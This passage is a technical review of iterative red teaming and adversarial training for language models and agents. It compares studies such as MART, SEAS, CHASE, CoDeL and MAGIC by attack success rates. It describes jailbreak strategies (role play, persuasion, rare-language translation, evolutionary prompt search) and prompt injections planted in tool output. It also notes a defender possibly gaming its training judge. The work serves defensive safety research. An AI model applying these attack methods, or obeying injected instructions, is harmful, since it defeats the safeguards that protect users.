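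For the first four rounds, the workers with no model to fool produced the better training data, as measured on the experts' test. After that, their data helped little, and by round 20 the model trained against adapting attackers made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on their data. Had the experiment ended after three or four rounds, as most studies with human attackers did, adversarial data would have seemed not worth the effort.

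### Time to find a failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, measured how long people needed to break a classifier. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they built a filter meant to block any continuation of a story that injures a character. The classifier inside it had 304 million parameters. They ran three rounds, each with a different method of attack:

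1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far, holding the total number of examples constant. An ordinary test on a random sample of about 100,000 passages showed no clear difference between the classifiers. The sample contained 2,447 injurious passages. The original classifier missed two of them, and its successors missed three, two and two.

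Ziegler and colleagues then had contractors attack all four classifiers with the rewriting tool. Each contractor attacked a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which it was. The average time per successful attack rose with every classifier, from 13 minutes for the original to 26 for the last. In a smaller test without the tool, which compared only the original and last classifiers, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44 (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). All four classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, so more blocking does not explain the later ones' improvement.

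If an attacker makes *a* attempts an hour and each succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/(*ap*) hours on average. If the pace stays the same, doubling that time requires halving *p*. Three rounds that reduce *p* by the same proportion would each need to cut it by about 21%.

The time an attacker takes to find a failure is more informative than the share of a fixed test set that a defender resists. A fixed set stops being useful once the defender resists nearly all of it, as happened with the random sample, while the time can keep rising. A fixed set also doesn't change in response to the defence. When an old attack stops working, a person looks for another, and the measured time includes that search.

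*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, describes attackers who included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They worked in small teams, each with its own category of harm or style of attack, and the report mentions no special software. Meta used their conversations for fine-tuning and other safety training. Over several rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

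Meta also replayed the successful prompts from each exercise on the next candidate model, which resisted 90% of them on average. The hourly rate on the 7-billion-parameter model fell by 75% over the whole series. If new attacks had failed as often as the replayed ones, it would have fallen by about 90% with each new model.

The report gives neither the number of rounds nor the rates in between, so readers cannot tell whether later rounds achieved less than earlier ones. If each round cut the rate by the same proportion, two rounds would each have halved it, and four would each have cut it by 29%. Meta was also changing the rest of the training over those months, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from red teaming (people playing the attacker to find failures).

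### How far to trust the clock

The time to find a failure also depends on the attacker's tools. Contractors using Redwood's word-suggestion tool took 26 minutes to break the final classifier, compared with 20 minutes to break the original by hand, so the tool offset most of the gain from three rounds of training. The final classifier took about twice as long to break as the original with the tool, and about 2.2 times as long without it. Because this ratio varied less than the times did, comparing defenders under the same conditions is safer than quoting minutes.

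Most of the contractors' successes were borderline, such as a passage that only implied an old injury. One researcher using the same tool took about an hour to get a character's unmistakable death past the filter. Another rating exercise covered ten successful passages per classifier, and the researcher doing the rating didn't know which classifier each passage had got past. The passages that got past later classifiers tended to be milder. The time needed to find an equally severe failure may therefore have more than doubled, though ten subjective ratings per classifier are thin evidence. The successful attacks in CHASE also became weaker over the rounds.

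Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), later judged the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs that a passage had been rewritten. Many contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the tool. He thought smaller batches and more frequent retraining would have forced the contractors to find new tactics. The longer times without the tool are some evidence against his suspicion, but the training data also included handwritten attacks, so neither test used an unfamiliar method.

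The study found little sign of the cycling that game theory allows. The final classifier caught most of the passages that had beaten earlier ones. Passages that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. This suggests that the remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not yet reached, which fits the failure-mode model. In the offensive-language study, the third retraining slightly worsened detection of attacks from the first two rounds, but most of the earlier protection survived. However, both teams kept old attacks in the training data, so their results do not show what happens without them.

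### Why developers turned to automated attackers

Human attackers varied their attacks and adapted them to the defence. In the offensive-language study, they used less profanity than workers who had no classifier to beat, and relied more on negation, figures of speech and world knowledge. In Wallace and colleagues' study, workers wrote more complex sentences as the model improved, and their data contained more distinct words and word pairs than either comparison group's.

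But attackers also change between rounds. Practice can make a later defender look weaker than it is, and fatigue can make it look stronger. Redwood's random daily assignments reduced this problem, and the other two classifier studies could check for it using models that did not change. Meta reported no such control for Llama 2. Model size also limits the evidence. Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of their classifier's failures came from a limited understanding of the text, which a larger model would have improved without adversarial training.

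The labor required was a more practical obstacle. Collecting 1,000 successful prompts for Llama 2 would take about 560 person-hours at the initial rate and more than 2,200 at the final rate. Each successful round makes the next one take more labor, and people still have to check the results.

Automating the attacker was hard because only people could judge attacks reliably. Ziegler and colleagues tried training a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed, since at least one had to be wrong. The error was often a false alarm, which didn't help find injuries that the classifiers had missed. The attacker also kept producing similar examples. Wallace and colleagues had also named lack of variety as the main drawback of automatic attacks.

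Automated red-teaming improved anyway. The survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes work from 2022 in which one language model wrote test questions for another without human help. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a 137-million-parameter attacker trained to explore found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. That model had scored 0% for toxicity on a fixed set of prompts. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of a trained attacker to harden its frontier models.

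Human red teamers remained part of the process. Meta used expert red teaming on Llama 3 to widen its test sets, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of human red teaming. But a model can write thousands of attacks overnight, which makes many more rounds of attack and retraining practical.

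## Studies that retrain both models and report each round

MART (2023) retrained its attacker and defender in turn and scored the defender after each of four rounds. SEAS (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed with three rounds that used DPO instead of SFT. Both started from defenders with no safety training and compared the results with ChatGPT or GPT-4, so their absolute scores are now of historical interest. SEAS remains useful because it tested every attacker against every defender.

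Three studies each used a different setting. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin et al., 2025) began with RR, an open model that already resisted most known jailbreaks. *MTSA* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) trained against attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation of up to five turns. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu et al., 2025) hardened a model that reads images as well as text. *CHASE* (2026) tested each of its defenders on five held-out attacks.

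| Study | Attacker; defender | Training | Test and metric | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, MART | LLaMA 65B for both | SFT | 752 handwritten prompts; share of unsafe answers | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Diao and colleagues, SEAS | Llama 3 8B for both | DPO | SEAS's own set of 2,000 prompts; ASR | 62.2% | 21.4% | 11.0% | 7.0% | – |
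| Diao and colleagues, SEAS | Qwen2.5 3B for both | DPO | Same | 44.4% | 27.6% | 5.9% | 1.6% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B; RR | SFT | Newest attacker, 100 behaviours, eight tries each; ASR per behaviour | 73% | 4% | 7% | – | – |
| Guo and colleagues, MTSA | Zephyr 7B for both | DPO for the attacker, reinforcement learning for the defender | Final attacker, 200 behaviours; ASR | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% | – |
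| Guo and colleagues, MTSA | Zephyr 7B; Llama 2-Chat 7B | Same | Same | 50.5% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 24.0% | – |
| Dai and colleagues, SecTOW | Qwen2-VL 7B for both | GRPO | JailBreakV-28k, a set of image-and-text jailbreaks; ASR | 19.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% | – |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues, CHASE | Hermes 4 14B; Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO for the attacker, GRPO then SFT for the defender | Five held-out attacks; mean StrongREJECT score | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 | – |

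The rows use different tests, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. SecTOW's developers gave the defender a short SFT stage that had already lowered its ASR from 19.2% to 12.0% before round 1. Wang and colleagues tested each defender against the newest attacker, so the rise from 4% to 7% does not mean the defender became weaker.

### The share removed by each round

In percentage points, the first round produced the largest drop in every series with a fixed test except SEAS on Qwen2.5. The proportional drops are less uniform. The next table gives the share of the remaining ASR or StrongREJECT score that each round removed.

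| Series | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 51% | 34% | 42% | 18% |
| SEAS, Llama 3 | 66% | 49% | 36% | – |
| SEAS, Qwen2.5 | 38% | 79% | 73% | – |
| MTSA, Zephyr | 43% | 28% | 23% | – |
| MTSA, Llama 2-Chat | 37% | 14% | 13% | – |
| SecTOW, from 12.0% | 78% | 50% | 53% | – |
| CHASE | 43% | 40% | 29% | – |

The proportional gains shrank steadily in four of the seven series and unevenly in MART. They fell after round 1 and then stayed level in SecTOW, and they grew in the Qwen2.5 series.

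The two SEAS series are the most instructive pair because Diao and colleagues ran the same procedure on two base models. They describe the results as consistent, and both defenders ended up much safer than they began. But the Llama series alone suggests that returns diminish from the start, while the Qwen series alone suggests that the second round is the most valuable. How much each round gains therefore depends on the starting model as well as the method.

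The gain from each round also depends on the test. On prompts from BeaverTails, a public set of harmful requests, the Llama defender's ASR fell from 24.9% to 7.1%, 6.1% and 5.1% over three rounds, so nearly all the gain came in round 1. The Qwen defender's ASR fell from 25.6% to 8.9%, 3.4% and 1.3%, with each round removing between 61% and 65% of the remaining ASR.

In SecTOW, the third round eliminated a larger share of the remaining successful attacks than the second did on all four safety benchmarks. On MM-SafetyBench, the hardest of them for the original model, the ASR fell from 42.8% after the SFT stage to 5.2% after round 1, 4.3% after round 2 and 3.0% after round 3. There is no sign of a slowdown between rounds 2 and 3, although at rates this low a few answers can change the proportions considerably.

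### Every attacker against every defender

Fixed tests don't measure how well the defender copes with an attacker that has also improved. Diao and colleagues measured this with a cross-evaluation on Llama 3. Each figure below is the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt.

| Attacker | Original defender | Round 1 defender | Round 2 defender | Round 3 defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
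| Round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The attack success rate of the original attacker fell with every new defender, from 54.9% to 3.1%, and that of the round 1 attacker fell from 88.2% to 7.1%. This is evidence against cycling, in which defenders learn to stop new attacks but forget how to stop old ones.

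The newest attacker did not become less effective over the rounds either. Its ASR against the defender of the same round went from 54.9% to 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0%, while the ASR on the fixed test set fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. Each time the defender retrained, the ASR of the attacker it had just faced fell by between half and three-quarters, and the attacker then recovered most of that loss or more than all of it when it retrained.

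Diao and colleagues conclude that after three rounds the defender is about as safe as GPT-4. It did better on their test set, with an ASR of 7.0% against GPT-4's 15.5%. Against the round 3 attacker, its ASR was 74.0% and GPT-4's was 66.0%, but that comparison favours GPT-4 because the attacker had been trained against models closely related to the defender. Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B scored 5.5% on the test set, close to the SEAS defender, but only 17.7% against the round 3 attacker. Two models can therefore look equally safe on a fixed test set even when a trained attacker succeeds far more often against one of them.

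On Qwen2.5, the defender came out ahead, with the newest attacker's ASR against the current defender falling from 32.9% to 25.9%, 6.1% and then 1.1%. This may be partly because the Qwen attacker was weaker than the Llama one. By round 3, it succeeded 57% of the time against the original Qwen defender, while the Llama attacker succeeded 95% of the time against the original Llama defender. But the ASR on the fixed test set also fell to 1.6%, so the defender did improve.

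The MTSA series amounts to one row of such a table, because Guo and colleagues tested every defender against the same attacker, the one from round 3. Its attacks were harder than those the early defenders had trained on. Against the Zephyr defender, that attacker's ASR fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. The ASRs of RedQueen and ActorAttack, two multi-turn attacks not used in training, fell similarly, from 57.5% to 19.5% and from 43.5% to 12.5%. For both attacks, the first round cut the ASR by a little under half, and each later round cut what remained by between a fifth and a third.

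### When a low success rate comes from a weak attacker

MART's last round suggests that testing with only the newest attacker can overstate how much the defender has improved. Between rounds 3 and 4, the success rate of newly written attacks halved, from 20.3% to 10.2%, but the share of unsafe answers fell by only 18% on MART's own test prompts and by 5% on a public set from Anthropic. If the defender had become twice as hard to break, the share of unsafe answers on these fixed sets should have fallen further. MART's attacker learns by imitating prompts that worked in the previous round, and it may have been running out of variations.

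To check for this problem, Wang and colleagues also ran each attacker on LAT, a hardened model that took no part in the training. The attacker's success rate per behaviour on LAT rose from 39% to 57% after the first round and 60% after the second. The attacker was therefore still capable when its success rate was only 9% against the round 1 defender and 7% against the round 2 defender.

Wang and colleagues also built their attacker differently from MART's. They had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten published papers on jailbreaks and gave those strategies to a reasoning model. The model analyzed its failed attempts, proposed a new strategy and tried again, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its successes. Fictional scenarios and role play made up about 25% of successful attacks on the original defender, more than any other strategy, but less than 5% of those on the round 1 defender. The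 attacker had switched to neutral technical language and indirect questions.

The second round achieved little on the main measure. Retraining the attacker raised its ASR from 4% to 9%, and retraining the defender lowered it to 7%. The second round appeared to help much more against a held-out attack, Simple Adaptive Attack, whose ASR fell from 100% to 96% in the first round and then to 38% in the second. Those figures come from a rule-based check. According to a model judge, the original defender had already withstood most of the same attacks, so the size of the second-round gain depends heavily on the scoring method.

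An attacker can also adapt without retraining. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CEMMA, a system in which only the defender's weights change. The attacker is an evolutionary search over a population of 60 prompts, each paired with an image. An existing language model rewrites promising prompts, transfers the structure of a successful prompt to a failed one, or identifies the difference between the two and applies it to other prompts. Successful attacks go into an archive. The developers rewrite the harmful answers as refusals and fine-tune the defender on the resulting examples, together with harmless ones.

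Shi and colleagues tested this search for up to five generations against a fixed defender. On SafeBench, the ASR rose from 38.6% for the starting prompts to a peak of 78.6% with GPT-5 as the rewriter and 62.7% with Gemini 3 Pro. These peaks are from the best generation of each run, so they somewhat overstate how well the search works, especially with so few prompts. Still, the search effort and the choice of rewriter changed the ASR more than many of the defenders' later rounds did. A curve from such a system reflects the defender's progress only if the search effort and the rewriter stay fixed from round to round.

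### How CHASE trains its attacker and defender

CHASE gives the fullest account of a co-trained series on held-out attacks. Its attacker starts without any jailbreak templates, so its reward determines what it learns. An attacker can cheat a simple reward by softening the request until the defender gladly answers a harmless question. Markasserithodi and colleagues guard against this by multiplying two scores:

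$$R = S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}, \qquad S_{\text{bypass}}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}$$

The ratings *r*, *s* and *c* are the same as in the StrongREJECT score, and *s* and *c* range from 0 to 1. The second factor is a judge model's rating, also from 0 to 1, of how much the answer serves the original harmful intent.

Suppose one rewrite draws a detailed answer to a harmless question and scores 1.0 for bypass and 0.1 for intent, while another draws half an answer to the real question and scores 0.5 for each. Multiplying the scores gives the genuine attack the higher reward, 0.25 to 0.10, whereas adding them would favor the harmless exchange, 1.1 to 1.0. The intent judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating on 100 examples, although the three human raters were co-authors.

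The defender trains in two stages. The first uses GRPO, with a reward of 0 for complying with a harmful request and at least 0.55 for refusing. The remaining 0.45 depends on the quality of the refusal, including whether it directs the user to something safe and constructive. The training prompts are about 800 plain harmful requests, which the model already refused, and about 800 successful rewrites from the attacker. The second stage uses SFT to make the refusals consistent.

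### CHASE on five held-out attacks

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested each defender on 100 requests from BeaverTails and 100 from JailbreakBench. The StrongREJECT scores below are averages over the two sets.

| Attack | Method | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model revises its prompt after reading each reply | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.248 |
| TAP | A similar search that branches and discards weak versions | 0.538 | 0.270 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
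| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm mutates and combines prompts | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.060 |
| PAP | A model applies techniques of persuasion | 0.559 | 0.270 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| Translation | The request appears in a rarely used language | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.088 |

The overall mean doesn't show how results differed by attack. For AutoDAN and PAP, each round removed a smaller share of the remaining score than the one before. For PAIR, the most effective attack throughout, the shares were 24%, 32% and 28%, with no sign of diminishing returns. Translation became slightly more effective after round 1 and stayed that way, although its scores were low from the start. By round 3, PAIR accounted for more than 40% of the mean, so future gains depend mostly on PAIR, where progress has been steadiest.

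PAIR is much more effective when it can adapt its prompts to the defender. The round 1 defender had an ASR of 0% on JailbreakBench's standard evaluation, which replays stored PAIR prompts written for other models. When PAIR could react to the defender's replies, its StrongREJECT score on JailbreakBench requests was 0.565. The two tests use different judges and measures, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap.

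The attack methods were new to the defender, but some of the requests may have appeared in training. One appendix describes training requests from BeaverTails alone, but another lists both BeaverTails and JailbreakBench as sources for the attacker's training. Any overlap would make the defender look somewhat safer on JailbreakBench than it is.

To test whether the choice of training attacks mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender in the same way, but on stored PAIR attacks instead of the CHASE attacker's rewrites. Against this defender, PAIR's score on BeaverTails requests fell from 0.629 to 0.080, but the mean score of the other four attacks fell by only 9%, compared with 51% for the CHASE defender. The published average reductions, 28.6% for the second defender and 43.2% for the CHASE defender, understate this difference because they include PAIR, which the second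 defender was trained on.

The ablation shows that training on one family of attacks transfers poorly. Markasserithodi and colleagues go further and credit the attacker's template-free exploration, which they think recovers basic patterns that many jailbreaks share. They also wanted to rule out the simpler explanation that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would work, but the defender in their ablation was trained on PAIR alone. To test that explanation, they would need to train a defender on a mixture of several known attack families.

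### Lower scores and lost ability

The first round of CHASE lowered the defender's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation and reasoning, from 7.42 to 5.50. The losses were mostly in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding and information extraction held up well. Markasserithodi and colleagues call the drop non-trivial. They report MT-Bench and over-refusal only for the round 1 defender, so the effect of later rounds on either measure is unknown.

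StrongREJECT scores in the safety curve can fall because the defender refuses more often or because its answers are less specific and less convincing when it complies. With PAIR on BeaverTails requests, the share of prompts that got past refusal fell from 92% in the untrained model to 53% after round 3, and the average score of the answers that got through fell from 0.68 to 0.41. Both are relative drops of about 40%, so the two changes contributed almost equally to the lower score.

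Harmful answers may have become vaguer because the defender learned to withhold detail, which would be a safety gain, or because it became worse at answering anything. The fall in MT-Bench scores makes the second explanation a real possibility, and repeating MT-Bench in each round would help separate the two. Other studies avoided so large a loss. The SEAS defender on Llama 3 finished with a slightly higher MT-Bench score than it started with, and MTSA's Zephyr defender scored 6.78 compared with 6.76.

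### Opposite trends in attack success and answer quality

In CHASE, the attacker's ASR against the current defender rose from 51% to 76%, but the average quality of its successful attacks, measured on the StrongREJECT scale, fell from about 0.92 to 0.4 and then 0.3.

On BeaverTails requests, 82% of the attacks in round 3 counted as successes, but the answers averaged only 1.8 out of 5 for convincingness and 1.45 for specificity. Many of the successful attacks therefore produced nearly worthless answers. The defender's reward may have contributed, since it encouraged refusals that steer the user towards safe information. A judge could mistake such a refusal for compliance and then give it the lowest ratings.

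On JailbreakBench, the quality of each success also fell, but the rise in ASR offset this in the third round, and the attacker's overall score barely changed, from 0.311 to 0.306. In that round, the defender's scores on the same requests improved against all four outside attacks (PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and PAP), even though it made little progress against the attacker it was trained with.

Both metrics are valid, but they suit different purposes. The combined score is useful to an operator who wants to know how much usable harmful help the defender gives. An ASR of 76% should still worry a developer who wants the defender to recognise disguised requests, because a more capable model that fails to recognise them might give better answers.

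### Whether three rounds can show convergence

The total reduction in the mean score grew by 23 and then 10 percentage points, which Markasserithodi and colleagues see as "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". But a total that cannot exceed 100% must eventually grow by smaller steps, whether or not the game is converging. A defender that halved its score in every round would be improving at a constant rate, yet its total reductions would be 50%, 75% and 87.5%, growing by 25 and then 12.5 points.

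The proportional cuts are better evidence, because the last one is clearly smaller than the two before it. But several curves fit the scores. If each further round also removed 29%, the score would be 0.082 after round 4 and would keep falling towards zero. If each drop were 43% of the one before, as the last drop was, the score would be about 0.095 after round 4 and would never go below 0.08. If the scores continued from the last two rounds under the failure-mode model's law of inverse proportion, the score after round 4 would be about 0.089. These forecasts differ by at most 0.013, so it would be hard to tell them apart after a fourth round, although they would be far apart by round 10.

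Convergence of a game also requires that neither player can gain by changing strategy, but the attacker's ASR was still rising, by 11 points in the second round and 14 in the third. Its overall score did level off, at 0.24 and then 0.22, so one of the two measures suggests an approach to equilibrium. The evidence would be stronger if a new attacker, trained for much longer against the round 3 defender, did no better.

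### Extra rounds, extra data and changes of method

Each round adds new attacks and another training run, and either can produce the gain. Diao and colleagues compared three successive rounds with a single training run on all the data from those rounds. On their test set, the single run lowered the attack success rate from 62.2% to 26.8%, while the three rounds lowered it to 7.0%. The defender from the single run also scored lower on MT-Bench, at 6.28 compared with 7.45.

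This conflicts with the failure-mode model, in which the number of attacks matters but not the number of rounds. But that model assumes that every weakness found is fully repaired. DPO discourages the defender from moving too far from a frozen copy of its starting model. Each new round replaces that copy with a safer one, so the defender can move further. The advantage of repeated rounds in SEAS may therefore come largely from better use of the same attacks rather than from finding new ones.

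The training method also affects how the ASR changes from round to round. When Diao and colleagues used SFT on the same data, the ASR rose from 62.2% to 67.9% in the first round and then fell to 32.9% in the second. With DPO it fell to 21.4% and then 11.0%. Their main results label the SFT figures as MART, although the first round of SFT in the original MART series halved the share of unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues also reran MART, on Zephyr, where three rounds lowered the ASR only from 74.5% to 48.5%. A rival's rerun is weak evidence about a method, but these differences confirm that a method's round-by-round results vary between studies.

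SecTOW's ablation has a similar problem. When Dai and colleagues removed the repetition from their system, the ASR on JailBreakV-28k rose from 0.6% to 2.6%. The figures for that version match those for the round 1 defender. Each round uses a fresh third of the source data, so the version without repetition also had only a third of the data.

A single run of ordinary SFT on a set of known image jailbreaks reached 0.6% on the same benchmark. It also made the defender refuse 20.6% of the questions on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions, compared with 0.8% for the final SecTOW defender. Repeated training therefore helped more by avoiding over-refusal than by stopping additional attacks on the jailbreak benchmark. However, MMMU is an easy test of over-refusal because few exam questions resemble dangerous requests.

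Several studies changed the procedure between rounds. MART added a safety instruction in the first round and sampled several answers per prompt in the last. After round 1, SEAS doubled the general training data mixed with the safety data, from 7,000 to 14,000 pairs, but kept the safety data at 2,000. This dilution could partly explain the smaller gains in rounds 2 and 3. To limit forgetting, Wang and colleagues retrained the original defender on all the attacks collected so far instead of continuing to train the latest one, so their second defender does not build on the first.

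### Sampling error, judges and stopping points

Gains in later rounds are small, and many of the test sets are too small to measure them. MART's fourth round improved the result by 8 prompts out of 752. The third round for MTSA's Llama defender improved it by 7 behaviours out of 200, which is less than one standard error of the difference if the two tests are treated as independent samples. Wang and colleagues' second round improved it by 2 behaviours out of 100. The first-round gains in the same three series ranged from 16 points in MART to 69 points in Wang and colleagues' study, far more than chance could produce. SEAS used 2,000 test prompts, enough for its third-round drop of 4 points to be reliable as well.

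These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Each curve comes from a single series of training runs, and a second series with different random choices might produce a different curve. The two SEAS series use different base models, so comparing them can't show how much of the contrast is due to chance.

Another weakness is that in MART, CHASE and the study by Wang and colleagues, the models that helped select or reward the training data also scored the main results. Human raters confirmed MART's improvement, but they rated only the original and final defenders, not those from the rounds in between. On the Anthropic prompts, they found a reduction of 60%, compared with 74% according to the reward model.

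Finally, the developers decide which round is the last. Ge and colleagues stopped when new attacks seldom worked, so the series was certain to end with a low ASR against MART's own attacker. Dai and colleagues stop SecTOW when the variety of attacks falls by 10% or over-refusal reaches 5%. That is sensible engineering, but it ends the series before the method would start to do harm. When they removed the over-refusal check, the final defender was no safer and refused 13.3% of the MMMU questions. Wang and colleagues chose two rounds for convenience. After only two or three rounds, a reader cannot tell a lasting plateau from a pause like the one in MART, where the proportional gain fell to 34% in round 2 and recovered to 42% in round 3.

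## Experiments that freeze one side or vary model size and compute

When both sides learn, a falling attack success rate (ASR) may reflect a better defender or a weaker attacker. Researchers can separate these causes by freezing one side while the other keeps learning, or by running a cross-evaluation like the one in SEAS. They can also vary the model size or the amount of computation each side uses, and check whether the result holds.

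### CoDeL with one side frozen

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran the freezing experiment on prompt injection. Their defender is an agent that uses software tools on a user's behalf, for example to read files or send payments, and the attacker plants instructions in the tools' output. The ASR is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

CoDeL's attacker improves through search, without being retrained. An existing language model, GLM-5.2, writes the injections, and a search program selects what to try next. For each user task, the program keeps a tree of options for when to inject, which disguise to use and what text to plant. It favours branches that often succeed, especially if the agent works normally for several turns before following the injection, and it sometimes explores branches it has rarely tried. Each round tries 15 injections per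 task.

The defender, Qwen2.5 7B, trains by SFT in the first round and then by a variant of GRPO that standardises each part of the reward separately. The reward is −8 for obeying an injection and +2 for resisting one, plus +1.2 for a step that advances the user's task or −2.5 for a wasted step. Acting therefore scores 3.2 if the content is harmless and −10.5 if it is an attack, while giving up scores −0.5 either way. With these values, the agent does best to decline only when it puts the chance of an attack above 27%, which discourages it from refusing everything.

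The frozen attacker in the table replayed the standard attacks from AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark. The last column gives the ASR on AgentDojo tasks kept out of training, where the untrained model's ASR was 36.4%.

| Run | Current attacks, first round | Current attacks, last round | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 29.4% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Attacker frozen | 40.4% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
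| Defender frozen | 27.3% | 66.2% | – |

With the attacker frozen, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly halved each round, reaching 4.5% within three rounds, and then gradually fell to zero. When both sides learned, the ASR fell by an average of only 22% per round, but this defender did better on the test tasks. The faster drop in ASR during training therefore did not indicate the better defender.

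A defender soon has little left to learn from a fixed list of attacks. When trained with a form of GRPO, it learns about safety only from groups of responses that contain both successes and failures. If each of the eight responses in a group independently had a 40.4% chance of failing, 98% of groups would be mixed. At a 4.5% chance, 31% would be, and at 1%, only 8%. Real failures cluster on particular prompts, so even fewer groups are useful. An attacker that keeps searching finds new failures, which slows the fall in ASR but gives the defender more to learn from.

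Both defenders faced the same test tasks, and the co-trained one also completed more of its users' tasks under attack (83% compared with 76%), so its advantage did not come from giving up more often. However, the test attacks came from AgentDojo, as did the frozen attacker's, so the result is evidence of better transfer to new tasks, not to new kinds of attack.

Yang and colleagues also credit the continued pressure for the defender's resistance to unfamiliar attacks. On AutoDojo and ASPI, two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face, the defender had ASRs of 8.1% and 12.4%, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign, the best rival defence. But they did not test the frozen-attacker defender on these sets, so co-training may not be the reason for the lead. They also tested on LatentDojo, which gives CoDeL's defender an advantage because the attacks come from CoDeL's own search.

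Results from Yang and colleagues give some reason to expect that a defender trained on a fixed list of attacks would do badly. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks to blend into the agent's ordinary work, without changing the attacker's goal. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%, and against another defence, TSGuard, from 8.3% to 54.2%.

With the defender frozen, the attack success rate rose to 66.2%, which confirms that the search can find better attacks against a fixed target. The search may lag when the defender keeps changing, because its tree keeps statistics from earlier rounds. For example, if a branch succeeded in 10 of 15 tries against an old defender and then failed 15 times in a row against the new one, its recorded success rate would fall only from 67% to 33%. This lag may explain part of the fall in attack success to 3.2%. The defender did become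 more robust, though, because its improvement on the test tasks doesn't depend on the search.

### MAGIC's claim of an equilibrium

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreaks with separate attacker and defender models, switching which one it trained every 15 steps. The attacker first learns 20 rewriting styles through SFT, and then both models train with GRPO. The defender earns rewards for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns rewards when the defender fails at either task, so it also tries to make harmless requests look dangerous.

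Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from several training stages against each other on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attackers grew stronger early on, the defenders soon caught up, and later attackers gained little. Wen and colleagues conclude that the two sides reached an equilibrium. But the test covers only attackers from one training series, and the results would look the same if the attacker had stopped learning.

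Another test compared the trained attacker with an untrained Qwen2.5 7B by having each rewrite 600 harmful requests once. Training raised the ASR per attempt from 37.3% to 58.0% against the original Qwen2.5 7B, and from 24.7% to 31.3% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker scored 9.0% and the untrained one 10.5%, a difference well within sampling error. Training therefore improved the attacker against other models but gave it no measurable advantage against the defender it trained with. That could happen if the two had reached an equilibrium, or if the attacker were stuck with methods the defender had already learned to resist.

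Attacks from outside the series support the second explanation. Five other methods, allowed several tries at each request, succeeded on 11 to 55% of HarmBench requests. Three of them wrote their attacks with Qwen2.5 7B without further training, the same model MAGIC's attacker started from. So there were more effective prompts that the trained attacker was not writing.

Wen and colleagues' own theorem also implies that their final 7B defender had not reached equilibrium. Their equilibrium is stricter than Self-RedTeam's because it requires the defender's best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends, and they prove that such a defender never gives a harmful answer. But the final defender gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks, down from 70.1%, according to the same judge that had supplied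 its training rewards.

The measured improvement also depends on the judge. On HarmBench's 320 plain requests, the ASR fell from 25.0% to 1.9% when scored by Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% when scored by GPT-4o. The defender may have learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard wrongly marks as safe, which can happen when the same judge trains and grades a model, or GPT-4o may be wrongly counting some of the defender's safer answers as harmful.

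### Does the attacker need to learn?

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both include a version that trains only the defender. Self-RedTeam's version trains it on stored attacks. MAGIC's version uses a frozen attacker model that writes new attacks but never adapts, so it is the better test of whether the attacker's learning matters. CoDeL's frozen attacker used a fixed list, so its comparison changed both the source of the attacks and their ability to adapt.

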